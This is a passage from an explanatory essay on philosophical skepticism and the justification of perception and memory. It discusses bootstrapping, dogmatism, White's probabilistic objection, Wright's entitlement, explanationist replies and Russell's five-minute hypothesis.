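This is an attractive way to amend reliabilism, because it fits how people learn to trust a new instrument. The article mentions radar speed guns, whose inventors probably checked them with a stopwatch and a measured length of road. The amendment requires less than knowing that a source is reliable, so it doesn't lead to an endless series of sources. But it implies that a baby's first glimpses of the world don't justify any beliefs, however good her eyes are. A skeptic will also say that we know about these tests only through our senses and memory. A defender of this view could reply that the tests need only have happened.

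Another compromise would let a source support its own reliability only with help from other sources. Melchior objects that even if we then knew that each of our sources was reliable, we could never know that all of them taken together are reliable, because there would be no other sources left to help.

Van Cleve accepted easy knowledge because he thought avoiding skepticism required it. Altschul finds easy knowledge so implausible that he doesn't see why skepticism is any worse. But skepticism does seem worse, because it implies that nobody knows where they live, whereas easy knowledge commits us to a strange verdict about people who test their gauges in a way that hardly anyone would.

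The more serious worry is that accepting easy knowledge might discourage people from using the dipstick. But a philosopher who accepts easy knowledge can still say that Roxanne should use the dipstick before crossing the desert, since she may be justified in a belief and still have good reason to check it. The arithmetic of the ten matches could help explain why, since an independent test would very probably expose a stuck gauge, which her own test never could.

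### Circularity without doubt

Philosophers who accept bootstrapping have to explain why it seems so bad. In *Easy knowledge* (2005), Peter Markie defended basic knowledge without giving up closure. According to Melchior, Markie thinks bootstrapping gives Roxanne evidence that her gauge is reliable, but she can't use it to answer someone who challenges the gauge. Cohen replied that the evidence shouldn't convince Roxanne herself, even if nobody challenges her.

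Bergmann answers, as defenders of Reid have, that whether circularity is a problem depends on doubt. He calls it malignant when the person seriously doubts or questions the source of her belief, or ought to, and benign otherwise.

If Roxanne suspects that her gauge is stuck, she has a defeater for her belief that the tank is full. She then has no justified premises, and recording more readings won't give her any. But someone with no doubts about her eyes can justifiably believe what she sees and go on to conclude that her eyes are reliable. Bergmann thinks we dislike circular arguments because we imagine giving them to someone who doubts the source, and then wrongly condemn them in every situation.

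Roxanne is a difficult case for him because Vogel describes her as having no doubts about the gauge. She has never wondered whether it is reliable, and nobody has told her anything bad about it. If her lack of doubt is enough to make her circularity benign, she can learn from her notebook that the gauge is reliable. But her test still seems worthless.

Bergmann could say that Roxanne ought to doubt the gauge. If she ought to doubt it because she has no evidence that it is reliable, a baby ought to doubt her eyes for the same reason, and the skeptic would be right that we need such evidence before trusting our senses. If she ought to doubt it because gauges sometimes break, that reason doesn't apply to babies' eyes in the same way. But Vogel stipulated that Roxanne has no information about gauges, so she doesn't know that they break.

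Perhaps we can't fully imagine this. Any adult who drives knows that machines go wrong, and our knowledge of broken gauges may affect our judgment of her. We could instead imagine a girl who grew up with a device that always correctly shows how much water is in the family's well, and who has never heard of a machine failing. It seems less strange to say that she knows how much water there is. But if she wrote down its readings and compared them with the device, we still wouldn't think she had tested it.

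Bergmann's distinction helps explain who may rely on a source, but it doesn't fully explain what is wrong with Roxanne's test. If the girl is already certain that the device works, the matches in her notebook can't make her more certain. If she thinks there is any chance that it is stuck, the matches don't reduce that chance unless we count the actual water levels as part of her evidence.

It may also be hard to stay in the situation Bergmann calls benign. Someone who reads a skeptic's argument may wonder for the first time whether her senses are reliable. On Bergmann's view, this makes circularity malignant for her only if her doubt is serious or if the argument gives her a reason that ought to make her doubt. He can say that it gives her no such reason, but she can't use a record of her own successful perceptions to find out whether he is right.

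## Replies since 2000: default justification, entitlement, best explanation and intuition

If trusting our eyes requires the kind of prior support that Roxanne lacked for her gauge, the skeptic is right to ask for it. Since 2000, some philosophers have denied that we need such support, while others have accepted that we do and tried to explain where it comes from.

### Experience as immediate justification

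On the view Pryor calls dogmatism, when it looks to a woman as though there is a hand in front of her, she is thereby justified in believing that there is one. He calls this justification "immediate" because it doesn't rest on her justification for believing anything else. She needs no opinion about her eyes and doesn't have to notice that she is having an experience. She would lose the justification if she learned that someone had drugged her, but she doesn't need evidence that nobody has. So Pryor rejects the first step of the skeptic's argument, that a source justifies beliefs only if we have independent reason to think it reliable.

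Pryor's view resembles Alston's principle about appearances, but Alston thought his principle was true only if perception was reliable. Pryor believes our experiences would justify our beliefs however unreliable perception was.

Only some of what we believe by looking is immediately justified. If a driver sees that her gauge reads "E" and at once believes that she is out of gas, her justification still depends on what she knows about cars. Someone who recognizes a policeman by sight likewise relies on knowing how policemen dress. Pryor's claim covers only what the experience represents, for example, that there is a light ahead. He leaves it to psychologists to find out whether we experience whole hands or only the flesh-colored surfaces facing us.

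Pryor also tried to state the skeptic's argument more fairly than skeptics usually do. The familiar version starts from the claim that we can't know that no demon is deceiving us. Pryor thinks this is unconvincing when the argument is about justification, because it seems reasonable to assume that nobody is deceiving us when we have no evidence that anyone is. His version is roughly this:

1. Any justification we have for believing that no demon is deceiving us rests partly on perception.
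2. Perception can justify a belief only if we have antecedent justification for believing that no demon is deceiving us.
3. So perception can't justify any belief.

Pryor grants the first premise for the sake of argument and rejects the second. By "antecedent" he means independent of the conclusion, not earlier in time. A detective who suspects the butler because she assumes that the murderer was left-handed can't support that assumption by pointing out that the butler did it and is left-handed. She needs a reason that doesn't depend on the butler's guilt. Pryor argues that Stroud's reasoning about dreams likewise depends on requiring antecedent knowledge that we aren't dreaming. If we needed only to know that we weren't dreaming whenever we knew anything else by perception, we might have both pieces of knowledge or neither, and the requirement wouldn't settle which.

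Pryor's case for dogmatism is that it fits what we would naturally say. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* gives the example of someone asked why she believes there is an apple on the table. "Because I see it" is a normal answer, while "Because I see it and have reason to believe that my faculties are reliable" would be strange. But this is weak evidence, because people leave out many things that everyone takes for granted.

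Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, asks why having a certain feeling should suggest that a belief is true. He argues that experience justifies our perceptual beliefs only if we also have justified background beliefs that such experiences indicate truth. Pryor answers that perceptual experiences differ from hopes and daydreams because they present things as being so. This describes the feeling well, but a hallucination can present things in the same way. A dogmatist can add that Kriegel's requirement seems to leave toddlers without justified beliefs, and that it raises Alston's question about what justifies the background beliefs.

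Michael Huemer defended a broader view, phenomenal conservatism, in *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001). It holds that if something seems true to a person, this gives her some justification for believing it unless she has a defeater. This covers memory and reasoning as well as sight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* reports the claim that rejecting the view is self-defeating. Huemer argues that people reject it because of how things seem to them, so if seemings couldn't justify beliefs, their rejection would be unjustified. A reliabilist can reply that her rejection is justified because she reasoned reliably, even if the view also seems false to her.

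A recent objection concerns conflicting appearances, such as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. If each appearance defeats the other, neither justifies a belief, yet we know that the stick is straight. *The problem of mutual defeat in Strong Phenomenal Conservatism* (2026) argues that we can't break such ties by comparing how strong or numerous the appearances are, and that we need justified beliefs that don't ultimately come from appearances. This counts against the claim that all justification comes from appearances, but much less against Pryor, who claims only that some of it does.

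Dogmatism is an account of how perception can justify beliefs in our actual situation. It doesn't explain how we could know that our senses are reliable, as Pryor says explicitly, and he doesn't expect it to persuade a doubter.

### Why Moore's proof persuades nobody

In *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, the French translation of a 2004 paper, Pryor argues that Moore's experience justifies him in believing that he has hands, and that Moore can become more justified in believing in an external world by reasoning from this. Pryor thinks the only faults in Moore's proof are in its power to persuade.

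Someone who doubts that there is an external world will also doubt that she can trust her experiences of hands. She can't rationally accept the premise while she has this doubt, even if she has no good reason for it. On Pryor's view, as *Scepticism as Resistance to Evidence* describes it, the skeptic has justification for the conclusion but can't justifiably believe it, because it conflicts with her other beliefs. Similarly, a patient may be convinced, for no reason, that the laboratory has mixed up her blood sample with someone else's. Her test result gives her good reason to believe that she is healthy, but she would be irrational to accept that she is healthy while still thinking that the result belonged to another person.

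Martin Davies offered a different explanation, which McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, sets out and tries to improve. Davies distinguishes deciding what to believe from settling a question. Someone deciding what to believe may notice that something follows from her beliefs and accept it. To settle a question, she has to treat it as open and temporarily suppose that she has reason to think the answer may be no. If Moore treats the existence of the external world as an open question, he can no longer rely on his experience of hands.

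Stewart Cohen made this harder to accept by changing his story about the red table. In the new version, his son already agrees that his father knows the table isn't white with red lights shining on it, and only wants to know how he knows. "It looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white under red lights" still seems a poor answer. McBride thinks the boy wants to know how his father settled the question.

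People are less bothered by the same reasoning when it concludes that we are not brains in vats whose experiences come from a computer. McBride suggests that this is because the father could have looked for a lamp, whereas a perfect deception leaves no signs to look for. He tests this by imagining a brain in a vat that will eventually seem to see a written message telling it what it is. For that brain, "the table is red, so I am not such a brain" seems as unsatisfactory as the father's answer, because waiting for the message would be a better test. The availability of better evidence also seems to explain some of our impatience with Roxanne, who could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick.

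### White's probability objection

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues, partly on probabilistic grounds, that an experience can't justify a belief unless we have independent justification for thinking that the experience isn't deceptive.

Suppose a woman has not yet looked at the ends of her arms. "Deception" is the hypothesis that she has no hands but that it will look as though she does. Let the probability of deception be 0.01 and the probability that she will have the experience of hands be 0.5. If deception is true, she is certain to have the experience. When she looks and has it, the probability of deception becomes

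(1 × 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.02.

Her experience has made deception twice as likely, so her confidence that she isn't deceived should fall from 0.99 to 0.98. Since she can't both have hands and be deceived, her confidence that she has hands can't be higher than 0.98. So however good her view of her hands, she can't become more confident that she has them than she already was that she wasn't deceived. If she had started with a 0.4 probability of deception, it would have risen to 0.8, and her confidence that she had hands could be no more than 0.2. Her trust in what she sees therefore seems to depend on prior support for thinking that she isn't deceived.

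Evidence often supports a claim while counting against something that follows from it. In one of Pryor's examples, you think it is 80% likely that Clio's pet is a dog, and then you learn that it has no hair. This makes it more likely that the pet is an American Hairless Terrier but less likely that it is a dog, because it may well be a fish or a bird.

White also uses a story, retold by Moretti, to show that his result is plausible. While a man is asleep, someone draws one of three cards at random and, depending on the card, replaces his hands with perfect fakes, leaves them alone, or removes them, leaving stumps. When he wakes, the chance that he doesn't have fake hands is two in three. Then he lifts an arm and seems to see a hand. This rules out stumps, so the chance falls to one in two.

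The red table gives a similar result. In *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, the table is equally likely to be red or white, and the light has a one in three chance of being red. Suppose the table never looks red if it is white and in white light, and otherwise always does. If it looks red, the probability that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the probability that it is not a white table under red lights falls from about 0.83 to 0.75. So after looking at the table, the father has less reason than before to reassure his son that it is not a white table under red lights.

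In one of several dogmatist replies, Nico Silins accepts the calculation but denies that it refutes dogmatism. He points out that something can be necessary for a belief to be justified without being part of what justifies it. A woman who is justified in believing that she has hands also has justification for believing that she exists, but her belief about her hands doesn't rest on that justification. Similarly, she may need justification for thinking that she isn't deceived without basing her belief about her hands on it. Moretti finds this unconvincing because White's result is that her confidence that she has hands can never exceed her earlier confidence that she wasn't deceived, and the most natural explanation of this limit is that her belief about her hands does rest on her justification for thinking that she isn't deceived.

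Another option is to change the rules of probability that White's argument relies on. His argument uses conditionalization, the rule that your new confidence in a claim should equal the confidence you previously had in it on the supposition that your new evidence was true. Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, argues that if we learn from evidence that we are not brains in vats, we have to deny that this rule governs all learning. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, defend dogmatism with a non-classical theory of probability. But the ordinary rules work well for medical tests and card games, so it would be better to have a reason for abandoning them other than saving dogmatism.

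The most promising reply questions what the woman's evidence is. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, points out that White treats it as "I am having an experience as if I have hands". Dogmatists think her experience also directly supports "I have hands". Miller proposes that looking should directly raise her confidence that she has hands, and that she should then adjust her other beliefs to fit. Suppose that before she looks, she assigns a probability of 0.49 to having hands, 0.01 to being deceived, and 0.5 to having no hands and seeing none. If looking raises the probability of hands to 0.9, only 0.1 is left for the other two possibilities. If they keep their old proportions, the probability of deception falls to about 0.002.

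This shows that dogmatism is consistent with the mathematics of probability. But it doesn't show that dogmatism is true, because the figure of 0.9 comes from the dogmatist's view of how much support the look gives. A critic who thinks experience has no such direct force will not accept that figure. The story of the three cards doesn't settle this either. The man knows how someone chose the card, so he has ordinary evidence that his hands may be fakes, and a dogmatist can agree that the look doesn't remove that evidence.

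Moretti gives a similar reply to Miller's but accepts that *believing* that it looks as though she has hands should make the woman less confident that there is no deception. This raises a difficulty that he has since pressed with McCain. They argue that an appearance can no longer justify a belief by itself once the person reflects on it. If so, dogmatism may protect the beliefs of a driver who is watching the road, but not those of someone who wants an answer to the skeptic because she has begun to ask whether her experiences are a good guide to the world.

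Disjunctivists, who include John McDowell and Duncan Pritchard, avoid White's calculation by describing the evidence differently. On their view, when a woman sees a hand in good conditions, her reason for believing in it is that she *sees that there is a hand*. Nobody can see that there is a hand where there is none, so this reason would rule out deception instead of making it more likely. An obvious objection is that a victim of deception would also think that she saw a hand, and the woman can't tell by reflection alone whether she is such a victim. Disjunctivists reply that she can have the better reason without being able to tell the two situations apart. This resembles the dispute about whether Roxanne's evidence included the actual levels in her tank. The skeptic will ask what entitles anyone to think that she is in the good situation.

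### Assumptions that stand fast

White's result would not trouble us if we had prior support for thinking that we aren't deceived. Crispin Wright thinks we have such support, but that it doesn't consist of evidence. He developed an idea from *On Certainty* (1969), a series of notes about Moore's claims to knowledge that Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the last year and a half of his life.

Wittgenstein thought that Moore was wrong to treat "Here is a hand" as something he had found out. If a blind man asked him whether he had two hands, Wittgenstein said, he would not look to make sure. If he doubted it, he didn't know why he should trust his eyes, since he might just as well test his eyes by checking whether he saw his hands. To check one thing, we have to take others for granted. A historian checking the date of a battle doesn't also check whether the earth existed at the time. *On Epistemic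 Entitlement (II)* (Wright 2014) begins with the passage in which Wittgenstein compares such propositions to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Wittgenstein thinks that leaving some things undoubted is part of what it is to investigate, and not just a result of lacking the time to investigate everything.

Wright (2004), in *Warrant for Nothing*, tried to turn this into a reply to the skeptic. He uses "warrant" for any good standing that makes it rational to accept something, whether or not it comes from evidence. Entitlement is the kind that doesn't. For example, someone who counts the chairs in a room assumes that her eyes are working. On Wright's account, she is entitled to such an assumption if it meets these conditions:

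- If she doubted it beforehand, she would have to doubt that the count was worth making.
- She has no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would depend on further assumptions that were no more secure.

Wright uses the term "cornerstones" for assumptions that support a whole region of thought, such as the assumption that there is a material world. He agrees with the skeptic that we need warrant for the cornerstones before experience can justify our ordinary beliefs, and that experience can't provide it. But he thinks an entitlement, which doesn't require a reason to think the cornerstone true, is enough. He rejects the first step of the skeptic's argument only because it demands such a reason.

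The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares Wright with Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Christopher Peacocke, who use "entitlement" for other views. Wright says in *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007) that Burge's and Peacocke's views are arguably closer to Pryor's.

Wright's view implies that Moore's proof fails, and he illustrates the fault with an election. We see a man put a cross on a piece of paper and conclude that he has just voted. It follows that an election is taking place. But he might have been rehearsing a play or testing a pen, so seeing him mark the paper is a reason to think he voted only if we already have reason to think there is an election. The inference is valid, but it can't give us our first reason to believe that there is an election. Wright says that the warrant for the premise doesn't "transmit" to the conclusion. He thinks Moore's proof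 has the same fault, because an experience of hands is a reason to believe in hands only for someone who already has warrant for believing in a material world.

This is compatible with closure. Wright can accept that anyone who is justified in believing that the man voted, and sees that this implies there is an election, is also justified in believing that there is an election, because the person already had that justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* explains that closure principles do not specify what makes the conclusion known, while on transmission principles it is known because of the premises. Wright (2012) writes in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement* that the most plausible first test of transmission is whether the argument could give someone a first-time reason to believe its conclusion.

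Pryor replies that a belief's justification can depend on something's being true without requiring prior justification for it. A proof of Pythagoras's theorem justifies a student in believing the theorem only if she follows it correctly, but she doesn't also need evidence that she is following it, because the proof is what justifies her. By contrast, a man who plans to walk to parking space 15 and drive home is justified in expecting to do so only if he has reason to think his car is still there. The disagreement is about whether perception can justify beliefs without prior justification of this kind, as the proof does, or requires it, as the man's expectation does.

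The election is like the parked car, because we know that people mark paper for many other reasons. A baby who sees a hand doesn't know how else such an experience could arise, so it is less clear that she needs prior warrant. Pryor therefore seems right that the election doesn't prove Wright's point about perception, though his reply gives no positive reason to think that perception is like the proof. Moretti argues in *The dogmatist, Moore's proof and transmission failure* that Moore's proof fails to transmit justification in one of Wright's senses even if dogmatism is true, but that this doesn't weaken the dogmatist's reply to the skeptic. That is plausible, because dogmatists say that Moore is justified in believing that he has hands before he draws any conclusion about the external world.

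### Is the trust only practical?

Critics object that Wright, like Alston in his practical argument, shows at most that it is useful to trust our senses. The objection is most pressing for the kind of entitlement Wright calls strategic, which follows Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction, or predicting the future from past experience. If nature has regularities, induction will find them, and if it has none, no other method will do better, so we have nothing to lose by using induction. Similarly, if our senses are reliable, we will learn a great deal by trusting them, and if they aren't, we will learn nothing about the world whatever we do.

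But we do have something to lose by trusting our senses. If a demon is deceiving us, we acquire thousands of false beliefs that we could have avoided by suspending judgment, as Sextus recommended. Trust is the better strategy only if gaining true beliefs is worth this risk. *Problems for Wright's Entitlement Theory* (2021) also raises doubts about whether we are strategically entitled to accept cornerstones.

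Wright can reply that his kind of trust is not practical in the ordinary sense. A patient may believe that she will recover because the belief comforts her, but the woman who counts chairs trusts her eyes to find out how many there are. Her aim is the truth, but that doesn't make her assumption more likely to be true. Sally, who thinks that everything she sees is a computer simulation, could claim an entitlement by the same rules. To find out what the simulation contains, she has to assume that there is one. She has no evidence against it that she couldn't explain away, and any argument for it would rely on assumptions that were no more secure. Wright could say that he never promised that only true assumptions would qualify, but Sextus's complaint that anyone may assume the opposite would still have some force.

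*Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* presents a related difficulty, the "leaching" problem, along with the "alchemy" problem. In the alchemy problem, closure seems to turn an entitlement into something better. We start with no evidence that there is a material world. We then gain evidence that we have hands, infer that there is a material world, and appear to have evidence for what we had only assumed. Wright's account of transmission blocks this by denying that the evidence passes to the conclusion.

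In leaching, risk spreads the other way, from the cornerstone to the ordinary beliefs that depend on it. Since hands are material things, we can't rationally be more confident that we have hands than that there is a material world. So if we have no evidence for this cornerstone and are only 50% confident of it, we can be at most 50% confident that we have hands.

*Epistemic Entitlement, Epistemic Risk and Leaching* (2022) reports that Wright concedes the risk but maintains that we are still rationally entitled to claim ordinary knowledge. The paper states the worry in terms of probabilities and offers entitlement theorists two responses. *Problems for Wright's Entitlement Theory* also uses probabilities and argues that in important cases a warrant without evidence can't secure evidence-based justification for ordinary beliefs.

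The simplest reply Wright could give is that we are entitled to be highly confident in the cornerstone, not just to act as if it were true. This would stop the risk that the cornerstone is false from spreading to the beliefs that depend on it. But critics can then ask again what makes high confidence appropriate without evidence that the cornerstone is true.

If Wright's reply works, it shows that we can rationally hold our ordinary beliefs, and that we may trust our senses without having proved them reliable. It doesn't give us evidence of their reliability, and Wright doesn't try to persuade someone who thinks the trust misplaced. Pérez Chico treats both entitlement and dogmatism as borderline cases. In his view, they soften Stroud's demand that a person understand from her own point of view how she knows things, but do not abandon it.

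### The real world as the best explanation

Some philosophers think that we do have evidence against deception, and that it comes from experience itself. They reject the second step of the skeptic's argument, that every reason to think perception reliable depends on perception. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Our experiences are orderly. A table that feels square usually looks square, and it usually looks the same when we come back to the room.
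2. Real tables would explain this order better than a deception would.
3. The better explanation is more likely to be true.
4. So our experiences probably come from real tables.

The argument relies only on how things look, not on the truth of what we see. If it works, it answers more questions than dogmatism or entitlement does. It gives us a reason to think that our senses are reliable, and it might persuade a doubter who still trusts reasoning. It also starts from something other than knowledge of physical things, as Stroud wanted. But it requires us to remember how things looked before, so it can't help against someone who also doubts memory.

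A demon who deceives us for no stated reason is a poor explanation of our experiences, since he could have produced any experiences at all. Skeptics therefore need a more detailed story. In a 1990 paper, Jonathan Vogel considered a computer that keeps a file for each object we seem to see. The file for a piano records its shape and position, and the computer uses these records to produce our experiences. Every ordinary explanation then has a counterpart in the computer, so the computer story seems as good as the ordinary one.

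Vogel argued that the real world explains our experience better than a computer deception does, because the deception needs an extra rule. Two pianos can't be in the same place at once, and we need no special law to explain why, because that is how things that occupy space behave. But two of the computer's files can contain the same position. To explain why we never seem to see two pianos in one place, the skeptic has to add a rule that forbids the computer to use such files together.

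Laurence BonJour made a similar point in a 2003 book with Sosa. A real square table explains our experiences by having the shape we experience. A demon has no such shape, so he has to represent a world of tables and work out what it would look like to us. BonJour thinks this makes the deception a more roundabout and less likely explanation.

McCain's *Explanatory solutions to skeptical problems* (2025) combines this approach with the view that our evidence consists of how things appear to us. On his theory, a belief is justified if it is part of the best explanation of those appearances. Hasan's *A Critique of Phenomenal Explanationism* (2026) questions whether skeptical hypotheses carry theoretical commitments that the ordinary view avoids. The ordinary view needs billions of objects, with light and nerves to connect them to us, while Berkeley's needs only minds and God. We may therefore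 prefer Berkeley's view if we count kinds of things, but Vogel's if we count rules.

Even if the ordinary view is simpler, that supports it only if simplicity is a sign of truth. In some cases it clearly is. "There is a cat in the garden" must be at least as likely as "There is a cat in the garden and a dog in the shed", because the longer claim can be false in more ways. But this doesn't help us compare a real world with a deception, since neither story is just the other with something added. We can't appeal to the success of simple theories in science, as Quine could, because we know of that success by observation, which the skeptic questions. The remaining option is that simple explanations are more likely before we have any evidence. Many philosophers accept this, though nobody has explained why the world had to be simple.

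On White's numbers, if we may give deception a probability of 0.01 because it is a poor explanation, the woman who sees her hands can be 98% confident that she has hands, and she doesn't need dogmatism. Moretti concludes that if we can use such considerations to set probabilities, dogmatism probably adds nothing to our defenses against the skeptic. If we can't, it is hard to say why the probability of deception should start at 0.01 rather than 0.4.

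Skeptics may not be able to dismiss explanation altogether. They choose hypotheses that would account for our experiences, such as a deceiving demon, rather than ones that wouldn't, such as a deceiving teapot. *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* (2017) examines whether skeptics rely on explanatory reasoning. A skeptic can answer, though, that the mere possibility that a demon produced our experiences is enough for doubt, whether or not the demon is a good explanation.

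It is also doubtful that ordinary people reason this way. A toddler doesn't compare the real world with a computer program before reaching for a ball. McAllister's *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification* (2026) raises this problem for McCain. A juror may hear conclusive evidence against a defendant but believe he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. She has good reason for her belief, but she isn't justified in holding it because she doesn't base it on that reason. Likewise, even if the real world is the best explanation of our experiences, our beliefs are justified only if we base them on this in the right way.

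Explanationists can say that people respond to explanations without thinking about them. If the furniture began to change color and vanish, even a small child would stop trusting what she saw. But her trust might come from the appearances alone, with strange events acting as defeaters, in which case dogmatism would describe her better. McCain adds that a person must in some way appreciate how her evidence supports her belief. Hasan argues that this condition has counterintuitive results and that McCain's account of appearances makes ordinary perception too intellectual. The explanationist argument may still be useful to philosophers who go through it, but it is a poor account of how everyone else's beliefs are justified.

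### Weighing intuitions

In *Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition* (2021), Michael Bergmann rejects all replies to skepticism that try to argue from our experiences to the probable truth of our beliefs, including best-explanation arguments. He thinks the strongest case for skepticism starts from the gap between our evidence and our beliefs. The skeptic says our beliefs are irrational if we have no good, noncircular argument from that evidence to those beliefs. Bergmann replies that this premise has much less support than the belief it would overturn.

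Bergmann finds this support in epistemic intuitions, which are seemings about such things as knowledge and rationality. When we consider someone who has the experience of holding a ball and believes that she is holding one, her belief seems rational to us. It may also seem that she needs an argument to get from the experience to the belief, but for most of us this second seeming is weaker. Bergmann concludes that we should give up the skeptic's premise. Like Pryor, he thereby rejects the demand for independent reasons. He is an externalist, but he intends his reply to work for internalists too.

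Moore left open why it was rational to be surer that his pencil existed than that the skeptic's premises were true. Bergmann's answer is that we have an intuition about what rational belief requires, as well as a strong feeling that the pencil exists.

In 2001, twenty years before the book, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich criticized this method, reporting that epistemic intuitions vary between cultures. They asked American students about a man who believes that his friend drives an American car. He is right, but only because she has replaced the car he knew about with another American one. About three quarters of the students of Western background said that he only believed it, while a little over half of a small group of students of East Asian background said that he knew it. If intuitions differ like this, it is unclear whose we should trust.

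Later researchers, including Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan in 2015, repeated the study and did not find the difference. In any case, the example is difficult, and disagreement about it wouldn't show that people disagree about whether someone holding a ball can rationally believe that she is holding it.

A more serious worry is that the strength of an intuition might have nothing to do with its truth. We have trusted our senses since birth, so we would probably find this trust rational whether or not it was. Bergmann can reply that the skeptic's premise also rests on an intuition, one that people usually notice only after some philosophy, so the skeptic has no case if intuitions are worthless. Like Reid's remark about reason and perception, this reply doesn't work against a skeptic who suspends judgment about all intuitions.

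Some people may find the skeptic's premise more compelling than the claim that their perceptual beliefs are rational. Bergmann can say that their intuitions are mistaken, but they could say the same about his, and he can't show them otherwise without relying on the intuitions in dispute.

Even someone who shares the intuition that her perceptual beliefs are rational may want more, because the intuition does not establish that her eyes are reliable. In 2006, Bergmann defended a theory of justification on which a belief can be justified if it comes from faculties that are working as they should, even when a demon ensures that it is false.

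## Defending memory without relying on memory, since 1921

Most replies to skepticism about perception take memory for granted. For example, the argument that real tables best explain our experiences relies on our memory of those experiences. Frise and McCain (2020), in *Forgetting memory skepticism*, cite Fumerton's view that this makes doubt about memory more fundamental than doubt about the external world or induction.

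### Why memory is harder to defend than sight

A philosopher can defend the senses without relying on them. Descartes's proof that God would not deceive him, whatever its faults, doesn't use anything he saw as a premise. Moon points out in *Skepticism and Memory* that nobody can defend memory this way, because following such a long chain of reasoning requires memory. On one reading of his reply to Arnauld, Descartes recognized this and relied on God to guarantee the proofs he remembered.

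A record of past successes, such as exams passed or poems recited, also can't show that memory is reliable, because we know about those successes only by remembering them. Moon concludes that any argument for the reliability of memory is either too complicated to follow without memory or too simple to support its conclusion.

We can easily exaggerate how much we use memory, though. Moon quotes Ted Poston's claim that even the thought "green here now" relies on an apparent memory that our words have kept their meanings. Moon replies that a small boy looking at something green has no such memory. If Moon is right, we can have some thoughts without relying on what we seem to remember, and we might be able to build a defense of memory from them.

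The skeptic's argument also takes time to follow, so if memory justifies nothing, nobody can reach its end and be justified in accepting it. But an example of Fumerton's, which Hasan retells in *The Reliability of Memory*, shows that this is less reassuring than it sounds. In some culture, people settle questions by consulting an eight ball. A skeptic asks the ball whether it is reliable, and it answers "No." She has no other evidence, so if the ball is unreliable, she isn't justified in believing that it is, but the people who trust the ball can hardly ignore its answer.

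### Keeping beliefs and recalling events

People who call memory reliable may mean that it yields true beliefs when it starts with true ones. Goldman called this conditional reliability. For example, a man who learned at school that Columbus sailed in 1492 may still believe it forty years later, although he has forgotten the lesson.

They may instead mean that when someone seems to recall an event, it happened more or less as she recalls it. The man can't recall Columbus setting sail, because he wasn't there, but he may be able to recall his classroom. Psychologists call memory for facts semantic and memory for events in one's own life episodic.

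A memory that kept every belief unchanged would also keep a person's mistakes. Episodic memory doesn't seem to work that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, the prevailing view is that it constructs recollections instead of retrieving stored copies. What a person hears after an event can affect how she later recalls it, which may introduce an error if she heard something false but may also correct one.

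### A world that began five minutes ago

In 1921, Bertrand Russell suggested that the world might have come into existence five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with a population that "remembered" a past that never happened. Tree rings and diary entries would be five minutes old too. Russell thought that nothing could disprove this, because there is no logically necessary connection between events at different times.

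Russell didn't think anyone should take the possibility seriously, and found it uninteresting in itself. He used it to show that everything in a memory belief happens at the time of remembering. When a woman recalls her breakfast, an image comes to her mind now. On his account, she trusts the image because it feels familiar, and a further feeling of pastness leads her to place the event earlier. All of this could happen even if she had never eaten breakfast.

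Russell admitted that it is hard to find any reason, except a practical one, to think that memory isn't a delusion. A dirty plate is evidence of breakfast only to someone who remembers how plates get dirty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* objects that the usefulness of trusting memory gives us no reason to think our memories are true.

Moon points out that Russell's hypothesis goes further than a demon who gives us false recollections. A man can know the name of his home town without recalling any scene from his childhood, so a demon who tampered only with his recollections would not affect this knowledge. Under Russell's hypothesis, even his stored beliefs are only five minutes old. But memory could still be conditionally reliable in that world. Frise and McCain note that it might work properly, and that people would still have false beliefs because they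 came into existence already holding them. So even a convincing proof that memory preserves beliefs well would not refute Russell's hypothesis.

In 1955, Richard Brandt argued that our beliefs about the past and about science fit together so well because most of our memories are accurate. He considered a hypothesis like Russell's but dismissed it as a fantasy without evidence. But according to the encyclopedia entry, the hypothesis doesn't need evidence of its own to be a rival explanation, as long as it fits the facts.

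Brandt could have answered that the five-minute hypothesis explains the facts badly. If the past was real, we can see why a woman's recollection of a wedding agrees with the photographs. If the world began five minutes ago, this agreement is one more feature it happened to start with. This seems a good reason to prefer a real past, but it depends on how well a great many beliefs fit together, and nobody can survey them all at once. Anyone comparing them must remember the earlier ones while considering the later ones.

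Two other replies try to avoid comparing explanations. Norman Malcolm and Sydney Shoemaker argued in the 1960s that we know how to talk about the past, and that nobody has this skill unless most of their statements about the past are true. Similarly, someone who calls toasters and clouds "rabbits" must mean something else by the word, so he isn't making a lot of mistakes about rabbits. But we think we have this skill because we remember using it, and people who came into existence five minutes ago would seem to remember the same thing.

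Sven Bernecker argued in 2008 that we don't ordinarily have to rule out Russell's hypothesis, because knowledge requires us to rule out only relevant alternatives. On his view, a woman might know what she had for breakfast without knowing that there was a past. This consequence is as hard to accept as other denials of closure.

### Harrod's lightning and Coburn's objection

In 1942, the economist Roy Harrod tried to justify memory by its successful predictions. Suppose a woman seems to remember that flashes of lightning are very brief. She sees a flash, expects it to end almost at once, and it does. Harrod thought that countless other things might have happened, and that she had grounds for expecting this one only if her memory was informative. He therefore took her successful prediction as strong evidence that her memory was informative.

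Harrod argued that someone need not rely on memory to know that she made a prediction that succeeded, because the prediction and its success can both fall within the "specious present", the short stretch of time that we experience as happening now. When we hear someone say "hello", for instance, we don't seem to recall the first syllable after hearing the second.

Harrod also needed to connect what a person remembers with what she should expect, without using facts she learned in the past. He relied on the rule that the longer a pattern of experience has lasted, the more likely it is to last a little longer. He thought reason alone could justify this kind of inference.

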